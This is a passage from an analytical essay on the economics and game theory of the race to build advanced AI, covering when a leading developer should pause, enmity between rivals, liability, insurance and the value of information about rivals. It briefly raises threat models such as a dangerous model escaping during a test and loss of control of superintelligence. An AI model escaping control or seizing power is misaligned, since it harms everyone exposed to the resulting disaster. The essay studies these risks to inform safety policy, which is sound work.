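A large enough disaster would hurt the company too. But a company can't lose more than everything it has, and it could also lose all of that to a competitor. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that the owners and managers of AI startups probably feel pressure to survive as well as to dominate the market. If defeat and disaster would both destroy the company, it has no financial reason to prefer one to the other.

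### The same decision with different judges

In the worked example, as before, racing and the rival's system each carry a 20% risk of disaster, a successful pause lowers the leader's risk to 5%, and the leader's own safe win has a value of 1.

A company that would not survive defeat values a rival's safe win at 0, the same as a disaster (e = 1). Pausing with a narrow lead is then worth nothing to the company, so its threshold confidence (q*) is 0.80/0.95, or 84%. A public that hardly minds who wins (e = 0.1) values the rival's safe win at 0.9, so pausing with a narrow lead is worth 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72. The public's threshold is therefore (0.80 − 0.72)/(0.95 − 0.72), or 35%.

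Both calculations score a disaster as 0. That may be right for a company's balance sheet, but most people would consider mass death far worse than a bankruptcy. Suppose the public scores disaster as −10 and still values the rival's safe win at 0.9:

- Racing: 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × (−10) = −1.20
- Pausing with a wide lead: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45
- Pausing with a narrow lead: 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × (−10) = −1.28

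The threshold is now 0.08/1.73, or about 5%.

| Judge | Racing | Pausing, wide lead | Pausing, narrow lead | q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that would not survive defeat | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0 | 84% |
| Public that hardly minds who wins | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 35% |
| The same public, with disaster at −10 | −1.20 | 0.45 | −1.28 | 5% |

The public in the last row likes the rival no better than before. Compared with a win by the leader, it still loses 0.1 if the rival wins, but it now loses 11 in a disaster instead of 1, so its enmity is 0.1/11, or less than 0.01. Because enmity is the ratio of these two losses, someone who dislikes the rival can still have low enmity if they have a lot to lose from a disaster.

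If the leader is 60% sure that its lead is wide, the company should race, while the public wants it to pause under either score for disaster. They can disagree even if they accept the same facts about the technology and the rival.

The score for disaster affects the decision only if a pause might prevent one. With a narrow lead, the risk is 20% whatever the leader does, so the −10 cancels out and only the 0.08 remains. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds an extreme version of this in a model of the race to AGI, where the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't affect a player's decision to delay or deploy. That result applies to a leader whose pause can't reduce the total risk, but not to one that could pause and still win.

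### How much risk a society should accept

An executive might object that executives would die in a catastrophe too. The economist Charles Jones has calculated how much avoiding one should be worth, both to society and to a purely selfish person.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who weighs faster economic growth against the risk of human extinction. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Another year of AI is then worth the risk if a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. By the values economists normally use, a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a person's annual consumption.

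People value their lives more as they get richer, so at some point the planner should stop. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the planner should stop after 40 years, when people consume 55 times as much and have faced a one in three risk of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption falls faster than that, as economists often assume, the planner should stop after four and a half years, when the risk people have faced is 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the planner should never start.

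In a second model, Jones looks for the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking to get growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which a higher risk aversion represents, and on whether AI also helps people live longer:

| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
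| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2, the 20% risk from racing is much too high if AI brings only growth, and even the 5% risk after a successful pause is slightly too high. If AI also halves the death rate, both risks are acceptable. But Jones compares building AI with never building it, so his limits on acceptable risk don't show that a society should accept a 20% risk when waiting a few months could lower it to 5%.

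Jones's figures do help to estimate how many people would die because of a delay. Halving a death rate of 1% a year would save 0.5% of the population each year, so about 0.25% would die because of a six-month pause. If that pause lowered the risk of everyone dying by 15 percentage points, it would save far more lives in expectation. About 5% would die because of a ten-year pause, so it would have to lower the risk by at least five points to break even. Many people consider extinction worse than the same expected number of separate deaths, as he acknowledges, and they would accept a longer pause.

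These lost years of life are also an externality, because a company's profits would reflect only part of what its customers gain from new medicines. The poorest people may have the most to gain from faster growth, and Jones expects them to be more willing to gamble than the rich. So the public doesn't always want more caution than the companies do, though the harm from a few months' delay is small compared with a 20% risk of disaster.

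A selfish person has reason to be careful as well. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the $10 million value that US agencies commonly place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. In the paper's baseline calculation, which gives no weight to future generations, the optimal spending on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP each year for a decade. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the average is 8.1%, but in a third of them the optimal amount is zero, because the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it.

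Executives' own lives should count for a lot in their decisions. But an executive who slows down gives up their own chance of winning, while everyone shares the added safety, and a less careful rival could still cause the disaster. Jones concludes that the labs' actions carry "huge externalities" and that without intervention the result is almost certainly inefficient.

### Why more competitors make each one less careful

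*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms in the race, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has negative value for them on average, but they still race. In an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

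The critical number also determines what happens if each firm gets more resources, such as computing power. AGI always arrives sooner with more resources. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also becomes safer, because they can do more safety work, but if there are more firms, it becomes more dangerous. A government that restricts chips to slow the race might therefore make a small group of companies less careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see some merit in having fewer competitors, and in a cautious public project that would encourage private ones to slow down.

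Competition could make companies less careful because they ignore the danger to others or because they fear losing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two causes. His model has three equal labs, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. A lab that speeds up endangers every lab but counts only the loss to itself, a third of the total. It also improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, at the other labs' expense.

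When the labs race, they pass through takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they agreed on a single speed to maximize their joint value, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. Gan then removes one cause at a time:

| What changes | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the labs race | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger its own research adds | 33% |
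| Being faster no longer helps to win the prize | 12% |
| The labs choose one speed together | 6% |

In this scenario, fear of losing the prize does more damage than ignoring the danger to the other labs. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, ignoring that danger does slightly more damage on average. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed how much computing power racing labs devote to research, and set the strength of the competition to match. He uses these numbers to illustrate how the two causes combine and doesn't present them as forecasts.

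Gan's agreed speed is the one three selfish companies would choose together, without counting the lives of people who own no shares in them or the benefits to customers. The best speed for society could therefore be faster or slower, but a public that scores disaster at −10 would presumably want at least as much caution.

Falling behind isn't always bad for a company. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes wait too long to enter a market because they hope to learn from a rival's experiments. It also finds that competition can cause firms to deploy too early, even when the timing that maximizes their joint profits is also best for society. A shared interest in waiting is therefore not enough to prevent early deployment if each firm gains by going first.

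### When the loser's safety matters too

In the worked example, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. In reality, even the developer that eventually loses could cause one before the race ends, for example if a dangerous model escapes during a test.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) mainly studies how information about rivals affects the danger, but in one extension of its model, overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's. Each state then has a reason to free-ride by relying on the other's precautions instead of taking its own.

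Let k be the weight given to the winner's safety effort, from 0.5 (both states' efforts count equally) to 1 (only the winner's counts). If neither state knows how capable it is, each state's safety effort is 1 − e(1 − k) times what it would be if only the winner's counted, where e is the hostility between them, unless that effort was already at or near the maximum. With equal weights, each state makes 45% less effort when e = 0.9, but only 5% less when e = 0.1. A hostile state cuts back more because some of its safety work would only make a rival's victory safer.

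The authors compare this to air pollution. Countries have cut sulfur emissions much more than nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985, and the authors attribute the difference to each country keeping more of the benefit from its own sulfur cuts.

Shared safety also widens the disagreement between the judges in the worked example. Suppose both developers' safety counts equally, and the leader pauses while its rival races. The total risk is then the average of 5% and 20%, or 12.5%, whoever wins. For the company that would not survive defeat, q* rises from 84% to 91%, because its pause now reduces the risk less if it wins. For the public with e = 0.1, q* falls from 35% to 14%, because the leader's pause now reduces the risk even if the rival wins. If that public scores disaster at −10, it wants the leader to pause however small the lead is.

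### Is a rival's victory a loss for everyone?

Supporters of racing can reply that the leader's defeat would also harm the public, so a leader that races to prevent that harm would be protecting others as well as itself. If an authoritarian state won, it might use AI to control its own people permanently and to coerce other countries. If a careless developer won, everyone would face a higher risk of disaster. Anthropic makes both kinds of argument about China in *2028*.

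The next table tests this reply. Disaster scores −10 for the public, while the danger of the rival's system and the value of a safe win by the rival vary. A value of −1 means the rival's rule would be as bad as the leader's win is good.

| Judge | q* if the rival's risk is 20% | q* if the rival's risk is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Company that would not survive defeat | 84% | 84% |
| Public, rival's safe win worth 0.9 | 5% | 58% |
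| Public, rival's safe win worth −1 | 49% | 67% |

For a public that doesn't mind who wins, a careless rival raises the threshold from 5% to 58%. Scoring the disaster as even worse would lower that by only about a point. Fear of the rival's rule raises the threshold to 49% even if the rival is just as safe. The reply therefore holds if its premises are true.

The evidence for the premises is thin. Anthropic's figures on Chinese companies cover transparency and misuse, not the risk of losing control of a superintelligence. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies might care more about avoiding a technological disaster because they take more care to limit casualties in war. This evidence is indirect, and they also note that the United States went ahead with the first atomic test while some of its physicists still feared it could ignite the atmosphere. In their model, a democracy is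 also less careful when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

The benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters of racing think, as *Against racing to AGI* argues. If superintelligence gave its owner less power than these supporters expect, a rival's victory would also do less harm to everyone else.

Concentrated power could be dangerous whoever wins. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, reports a speech in which Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian assistant minister, warned that a leader using AI to build better AI might pull ahead so quickly that outside scrutiny and institutional checks stopped working. He didn't limit this warning to authoritarian countries. The decision depends on how much worse the rival's victory would be than the leader's. If the public thinks there is an even chance that the leader's own win would end in the same kind of lasting domination,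 also worth −1, the public's threshold falls from 49% to 35%.

It still matters who wins the race, because courts, elections and a free press might restrain a winning company or government, and people who live under an authoritarian government have fewer protections to begin with. But a leader that uses this argument has to show that those checks would survive its own victory. It also has to consider people in countries with no developer in the race, who may distrust both sides and would share fully in the harm from a disaster.

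### Losing to a company and losing to a state

When one company overtakes another in the same country, most of what the loser gives up goes to the winner. Customers switch to the better product, and investors and employees may follow. The public loses little unless the new leader is less careful or becomes a monopoly. So a company's e toward a competitor can be near 1 while the public's e is close to zero.

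A state that falls behind may be less able to protect its citizens. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that enmity between states can be high either because they are already rivals or because the technology is so powerful that losing would badly damage the loser's security. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks to build the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Even bitter rivals wouldn't take great risks to be first with a slightly better fighter jet.

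Experts disagree about how powerful AGI would be. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) discusses whether it would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the ability to cause destruction. A state could lose a great deal by coming second if AGI changed the nuclear balance, but winning would offer much less protection if AGI mainly spread destructive abilities.

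A company and the public might also disagree about whether the lead is wide. Suppose an American company is two months ahead of another American company and eight months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival. It would probably lose first place if it paused for three months, so it would see its lead as narrow. But the United States would still be at least five months ahead of China, which may be all the public cares about. The company can't justify racing by pointing to China if a pause would only let another American company pass it, unless the other company is more dangerous.

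### Bringing private costs closer to shared ones

Governments could make developers bear more of the risk they create by holding them liable for harm. This would give a company a reason to prevent accidents it would survive. Liability does much less to prevent the largest disasters, because a ruined company cannot pay. In the worked example, the company that would not survive losing the race already scores a disaster as 0, so a fine afterwards would not change its decision.

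A charge in advance could lower q*, the company's threshold for pausing. Suppose each developer must pay its risk of disaster multiplied by the value of winning before it builds the decisive system. The company would pay 0.20 if it races, 0.05 if it pauses and still wins, and nothing if it pauses and loses, because it then never builds the system. The values of these outcomes become 0.60, 0.90 and 0, and q* falls from 84% to 67%. If the charge is twice as high, q* falls to 47%. That would be too low if the rival were careless and paid no charge, because the public's threshold in that case was 58%. Setting the charge would also require someone to estimate the risk, which is the hardest part.

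*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes mandatory insurance against catastrophes, with insurers enforcing minimum safety measures on the companies they cover. No insurer could pay for the end of civilization, so in the worst cases the benefit would have to come from those safety measures.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recommends combining private liability with prize sharing, which reduces how much the loser gives up. If the winner kept 60% of the prize and the loser received 40%, the company's threshold would fall from 84% to 64%. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that a slower pace is easier to support if firms take account of even some of society's losses.

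The main current agreement doesn't make companies pay for any of this. On September 29, 2026, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but it is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in his model, because each lab would gain as much as before from going faster. In the model, even if every lab raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, partly because the labs would race harder. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, goes further than the accord, asking whether governments should tax AI chips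 and use the money to subsidize safety. He thinks spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of US GDP, would be easy to justify. The signatories say it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law over time, which would make the audits compulsory but still let each company choose its speed.

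## What better information about rivals is worth

A leader that doesn't know how far ahead it is can try to find out before it chooses. It could track a rival's chip purchases, pay for intelligence, or propose that both sides admit inspectors. All of these take money or time, and some also reveal something about the leader to the rival. The value of information is how much learning it first improves a decision, on average.

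### One leader learning alone

In the worked example with e = 0.5, a leader that sees a 60% chance that its lead is wide will race, because racing is worth 0.80 and pausing is worth 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.73. If it could first learn whether its lead was wide, it would pause when the lead was wide and race when it was narrow. That is worth 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.89, so perfect information is worth 0.89 − 0.80 = 0.09. The entire gain comes from reducing the total risk of disaster from 20% to 11%.

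Real sources make mistakes. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, a tutorial for public health researchers, consider a study worthwhile if the expected benefit from its imperfect results exceeds its cost. Suppose the leader has an analyst who is right 80% of the time, whether the lead is wide or narrow. There is a 48% chance that the analyst will correctly report a wide lead, in which case the leader gains 0.15 by pausing. But there is an 8% chance that the analyst will report a narrow lead as wide, in which case the leader loses 0.40 by pausing. The analyst is therefore worth 0.48 × 0.15 − 0.08 × 0.40 = 0.04.

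An analyst who is right 60% of the time is worth nothing to the leader, because the leader would race whatever the analyst said. Even after hearing that its lead is wide, the leader would be only 69% sure of it, below its threshold confidence (q*) of 73%. At this starting point, an analyst has to be right more than 64% of the time to be worth hearing.

| Chance of a wide lead before learning | Value of perfect information | Value of an analyst who is right 80% of the time | Value of an analyst who is right 60% of the time |
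|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 73% (q*) | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0 |

Information is worth most near q* because racing and pausing are almost equally good there, so even weak evidence can change the choice. Further away, the leader has a good reason to prefer one option, and only strong evidence should change its mind. Health economists see the same pattern. *Value of information analysis of an early intervention for subthreshold panic disorder* estimates that removing all uncertainty about a treatment would be worth up to €141.2 million to the healthcare system. The estimate is highest at the price per year of healthy life that made it hardest to tell whether the treatment was worth buying.

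Two analysts can be right equally often and still differ greatly in value. Suppose one never reports a narrow lead as wide but recognizes only two thirds of wide leads. The other recognizes every wide lead but also reports half of the narrow ones as wide. If the chance of a wide lead is 60%, both are right 80% of the time, but the first analyst is worth 0.06 and the second 0.01. Secrecy tends to produce the more harmful mistake of reporting a narrow lead as wide, because someone who looks for a hidden model and finds nothing is likely to conclude that the lead is wide.

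Weak evidence can become useful when there is more of it. If two independent analysts are each right 60% of the time and both report a wide lead, the leader will be 77% sure and should pause. Together the two analysts are worth a little under 0.01. They have to be independent because two analysts who have heard the same rumor count as one source.

A leader that fears its rival more needs better evidence. At e = 1, perfect information is still worth 0.09 to a leader that sees a 60% chance of a wide lead. But the analyst who is right 80% of the time is worth only 0.008, because a false report of a wide lead now means a loss of 0.80. A very hostile government could therefore be right to ignore intelligence that a less hostile one would act on.

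The leader could study the technology instead of its rival. In the three cases from the discussion of unknown danger, the technology is safe even if raced (80%), safe only if slowed (15%) or unsafe either way (5%), and the same case applies to both developers. A leader that learned which case was true would pause only if slowing could help. Knowing this is worth 0.09, the same as knowing the lead. Once the leader knows either fact, learning the other adds nothing. A leader with a wide lead loses nothing by pausing, even if the technology is safe, and a leader that knows the technology is safe only if slowed gains nothing by racing, even if its lead is narrow. This result depends on the rival facing the same danger, but it suggests that money spent on testing models can partly replace money spent on watching competitors.

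### Can free information do harm?

Perfect information had a positive value everywhere in the table, and no source had a negative one. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value, so a rational person should always make a free and relevant observation before choosing. Someone who looks first can choose the best option for each thing they might see, and this can't be worse on average than choosing one option for every case. Frank Ramsey had the idea earlier in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

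The proof needs some assumptions, which Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* examines closely. The observation must take no money, time or other resources. The person must update their beliefs correctly and then choose the option with the highest expected value. And looking must not affect any event that the options' success depends on.

Ahmed and Salow give an example in which looking makes you worse off. A clock without markings has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, and you can see its position only to within one step either way. For 60 cents you can buy a bet that pays $1 if the hand is at an odd number, or the same bet on even numbers. If the hand is at 53, after a glance you know only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you bet on even and lose. The same happens wherever the hand points, so you should refuse to look. Philosophers dispute whether evidence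 works this way. The example also relies on a question that requires much finer detail than the person can see, whereas a leader usually wants a rough answer about whether it is far ahead.

A more ordinary danger is that the leader updates badly on what it hears. If it took the analyst who is right 60% of the time at face value and paused after every report of a wide lead, it would do 0.01 worse on average than if it had ignored the analyst.

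The assumption that gathering information doesn't affect events fails in an AI race. A rival may notice that the leader is looking, or demand to see the leader's work in return, and may then change its speed or its precautions. The leader's choice will then lead to a different result from the one it calculated. *On Value and Strategic Role of Information in Semi-Normalized Decisions* makes the related point that, for decisions in general, acquiring information publicly can change its value.

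### When every team learns

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race shows how much harm shared information could do. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu). The team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The outcomes have the same values as in the worked example.

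A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping every precaution, while capabilities can differ by as much as µ. Ability therefore mostly decides the race when µ is high, but a team can often win by being reckless when µ is low.

Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, races in which each knows only its own, and races in which everyone knows everything. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these results:

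| What the teams know | Risk of disaster | Average value of the race to each team |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0.50 |
| Only their own capability | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Both capabilities | 5/12 | 0.29 |

When two teams know nothing, each has an even chance of winning. If one lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, which is worth 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its system is one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.005. Neither team gains anything by lowering its safety level, so both take full precautions.

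A team that knows only its own capability (x) chooses a safety level of x/2. A weak team will probably lose, and the extra danger from a lower safety level matters to it only if it wins. It therefore lowers its safety level in the hope of beating a rival that is also weak. The more capable team always wins in this case, and the higher of two random capabilities is 4/3 on average. The winner's average safety level is therefore 2/3, so the risk is 1/3.

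When both capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap between them. Suppose the leader is 0.25 ahead. If it takes full precautions, its rival can win with a safety level just below 0.75, and will do so because a win with a 75% chance of being safe is worth more to it than losing. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level until overtaking is no longer worthwhile. In this case it must drop to 0.25, which means it wins with a 75% risk of disaster.

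In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, full precautions require a gap of at least 1, but the gap is smaller in three races out of four. A small gap is dangerous because a trailing team can get ahead with only a small cut in safety, and the leader has to make that cut unattractive. The problem disappears if the teams don't mind much who wins. At e = 0.1, for example, a gap of 0.25 is enough for full precautions.

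Lower enmity can make openness the safer policy. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both teams' capabilities are public. But with e = 0.5 and µ = 2, openness is again slightly riskier, at 23% compared with 19%.

More competitors can make openness much more dangerous. With e = 1 and µ = 10, two teams face a risk of about 1% if they know only their own capabilities and 10% if everything is public. With five teams, the risk falls to 0.5% when capabilities are private and rises to 22% when they are public. A weak team is less likely to win against four others, which lowers the risk when capabilities are private. But the best two of five teams are usually close in capability, and if they know it, they cut corners on safety. This matters for a leader with several American competitors a few months behind it.

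Armstrong and colleagues call this effect a curse of too much information. When their report came out in 2013, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *A model of AI development* looked forward to citing it whenever people complained that MIRI, an AI safety research institute, was too secretive. Another objected that whoever chooses a model's factors controls its result, and that this model leaves out a company's interest in its reputation for safety.

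The safest case in the model, where teams don't know their own capabilities, isn't really available to a modern AI company. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that research teams were effectively in that position, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies with working systems know far more today, so their choice is between keeping their capabilities private and making them public.

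### When luck also decides the race

In Armstrong's model, even the slightest advantage guarantees a win. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the rest of the model but let the weaker side win by luck. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−m × its lead in performance)), where m is called decisiveness. At m = 0, each state has an even chance whatever it does. As m rises without limit, the state with the better performance becomes certain to win, as in Armstrong's model. Roussel and colleagues use the same kind of formula, with 1/σ in place of m.

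Luck weakens the temptation to cut corners because a small advantage no longer buys a certain win. The effect is easiest to see in a dead heat that both states know about. Their safety level then works out at 2/(m × e), or 1 if that is lower. The last column below uses e = 0.9:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Safety level in a known dead heat |
|---|---|---|
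| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.22 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |

Even bitter rivals that know they are level take every precaution at m = 2, but almost none at m = 20. In Armstrong's version, two states that are exactly level take no precautions.

Openness is most dangerous when rivals are tied, so that case doesn't settle whether openness or secrecy is safer on average. If revealing capabilities shows that two states are far apart, the weaker one stops taking risks for a prize it can't win. But states that discover they are close cut their precautions to get ahead. Secrecy avoids that danger but also loses the benefit of showing weaker states that they can't win. A state that wrongly believes it is behind may take risks for nothing, as the United States did over the supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union.

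Decisiveness (m) determines which effect is larger. In a simulation with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is more dangerous than secrecy when m is above about 6, and less dangerous when m is lower. As decisiveness falls and luck matters more, states that know they are close to their rivals quickly restore their precautions, because cutting precautions helps them less. Under secrecy, much of the danger comes from states that know they are weak and suspect they are behind, and these states give up risky behavior more slowly.

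In a summary of their paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that information is hazardous only when the race is highly decisive. They argue that AI labs published their results and still invested in safety because the labs were too unsure of the path ahead to benefit from cutting corners. They also warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

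That warning applies to the number 6, which holds only for one combination of enmity and µ. When luck plays no part, Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49% at these settings whether capabilities are private or public. The extra danger from openness in the simulation therefore shrinks again in extremely decisive races. It wouldn't shrink at higher µ, as the results for µ = 10 show.

The most robust result is that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When neither state knows its rival's capability, the risk always rises with decisiveness (m), unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that a completely decisive race is riskier than one decided by luck, though in their simulations the risk rises sharply over most of the range of m.

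No one has measured m for the AI race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how confident people are about the research. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. It spent far more on the project and later accepted the risks of the first test. The example fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then. Its enmity toward Germany had risen along with its confidence, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from decisiveness.

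The same test gives mixed results for AI. The leading company has changed several times in three years, which suggests that a small advantage doesn't guarantee much. But progress has become faster and more predictable since 2023, when Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that most experts thought transformative AI was decades away. If AI that does AI research lets a small lead grow quickly, the race may now be decisive enough to make a close contest dangerous. In that case, the best time to share information was several years ago, when companies were less sure how to win.

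How hostile the rivals are may matter as well as how close they are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a trailing state holds back a risky technology until it catches up if the two sides are only moderately hostile or if the trailing state isn't very capable. A capable state facing a bitter enemy may not wait. Emery-Xu and colleagues also report a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A leader therefore can't assume that proof of a wide lead will calm a bitter enemy.

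### Secret knowledge and shared knowledge

Good's theorem concerns one person whose learning changes nobody else's behavior. These models are therefore consistent with it, even though both teams in Armstrong's race do worse when they know more.

We can use Armstrong's race to separate the two situations. Again, e = 1 and µ = 2, and two teams know neither team's capability and take full precautions. One team then secretly learns both capabilities, while the other carries on as before. The informed team changes nothing and wins safely if it is ahead, but if it is behind by less than 1, it gives up just enough safety to overtake.

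| Who knows the capabilities | Value to the first team | Value to the second team | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Only the first team, in secret | 0.71 | 0.125 | 1/6 |
| Both teams | 0.29 | 0.29 | 5/12 |

The informed team gains, as Good's theorem implies. Its rival loses more than the informed team gains, and everyone else now faces a one-in-six risk of disaster. If the second team also finds out, both end up worse off than when they started. Each team therefore has a reason to spy, even though both would prefer that neither could.

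Economists have long argued about whether information can hurt the person who gets it. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, describe a game where moving first is an advantage. Seeing the first player's move hurts the second player, who would do better if the first player couldn't count on being seen. They prove that in almost any game, some change in information can leave a player worse off, unless something limits which changes are possible.

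Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that examples in which better information hurts a player compare two different games. When he places both situations inside one larger game with incomplete information, and only one player's information improves, that player can't be worse off at equilibrium. The practical question for a leader is whether its rival knows what it has learned, because the harm comes from the rival's response.

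Information can also prevent an agreement. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) is the classic source for the idea that information can be worth more to individuals than to society. In the standard insurance example, two farmers who don't know whose crop will fail can agree to share the loss, but once a perfect forecast tells them, the one whose crop will survive has no reason to sign. Similarly, in Goldstein and Salib's footrace, a runner who learns they have a long head start no longer has a reason to cancel the race. Developers that want a truce should therefore agree on it before they compare capabilities, though they would still need a way to check that the other side was complying.

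Public information can do harm outside races too. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) studies people who want their actions to fit the facts but also to match what others do. More public information always helps if they have no useful private information, but it can help or hurt if they do. AI developers are in a similar position, because each has its own estimate of the race but also reacts to public announcements and leaderboards. An impressive demonstration could make several companies race harder at once, even if some had good private reasons to think it meant little.

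### Whether to look, and whether to show

A leader that can privately improve its estimate of its lead should usually do so if the estimate is near q* and the cost is modest. The public benefits most when the leader would otherwise have raced as a precaution. In the worked example, a leader that sees a 60% chance of a wide lead would have raced, and learning the truth cuts the total risk from 20% to 11%. A leader that sees a 90% chance would have paused. Learning the truth is worth 0.04 to that leader, but the total risk stays at 6.5%. The leader gains only by racing when its lead turns out to be narrow, and its system is then as dangerous as its rival's would have been. In Armstrong's race, where both teams start out fully careful, the same kind of learning makes the world more dangerous.

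Deciding whether to reveal its own position is harder for a leader. If it is far ahead in a race with moderate enmity, disclosure might persuade its rival that cutting corners is pointless. Disclosing a slight lead could instead intensify the race. But a leader can't hide a narrow lead by disclosing only wide ones, because rivals that understand this policy will take silence as a sign that they are close. It would have to decide whether to disclose before it knew the size of its lead, or let an outside body publish its position on a fixed schedule.

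The leader could also be selective about what it shares. Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend sharing safety knowledge, partly because the eventual loser could cause a disaster too. A safety method that takes no time to use lets a rival become more careful without falling behind, and sharing it need not reveal how close the two sides are.

Both models also assume that each side's capability is drawn independently and at random, which fits a real leader poorly. AI companies hire from each other, buy similar chips and copy each other's methods, so their capabilities are probably closer together than independent random draws would put them. That makes public comparisons more dangerous. But if everyone already knows that the top companies are a few months apart, secrecy hides much less than it does in the models.

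The models are also static. Each side chooses its safety level once, and neither can observe a rival's choice and respond. A commenter asked in 2013 what would happen over several rounds, when each move could reveal what a team believed. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also criticize Armstrong's model for being static, since it doesn't allow one side to stop and the other to follow. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information could do more good where agreements are possible, because each side could make its restraint depend on what it saw the other do. A leader may therefore want to know whether its rival has stopped, even if it would be safer not knowing how capable that rival is. How much this knowledge helps depends on the detection lag, which neither model includes.

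## Models of when a leader can afford to pause

A real leader can slow down, watch what its rival does and speed up again, which might make a pause less risky than it is in a static model. In the three models below, developers keep making choices as the race goes on. Two are by Fudenberg and Koh, and one is by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe.

### Keeping pace with safety

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm's capability grows at a speed the firm chooses, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and how prepared institutions are, rises at a fixed rate g, also between 0 and 1. If g = 0.5, the threshold takes two years to rise as much as capability does in one year of racing.

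A disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. It can then happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the risk of disaster per year, stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above the threshold. A pause removes this hazard only once safety has caught up.

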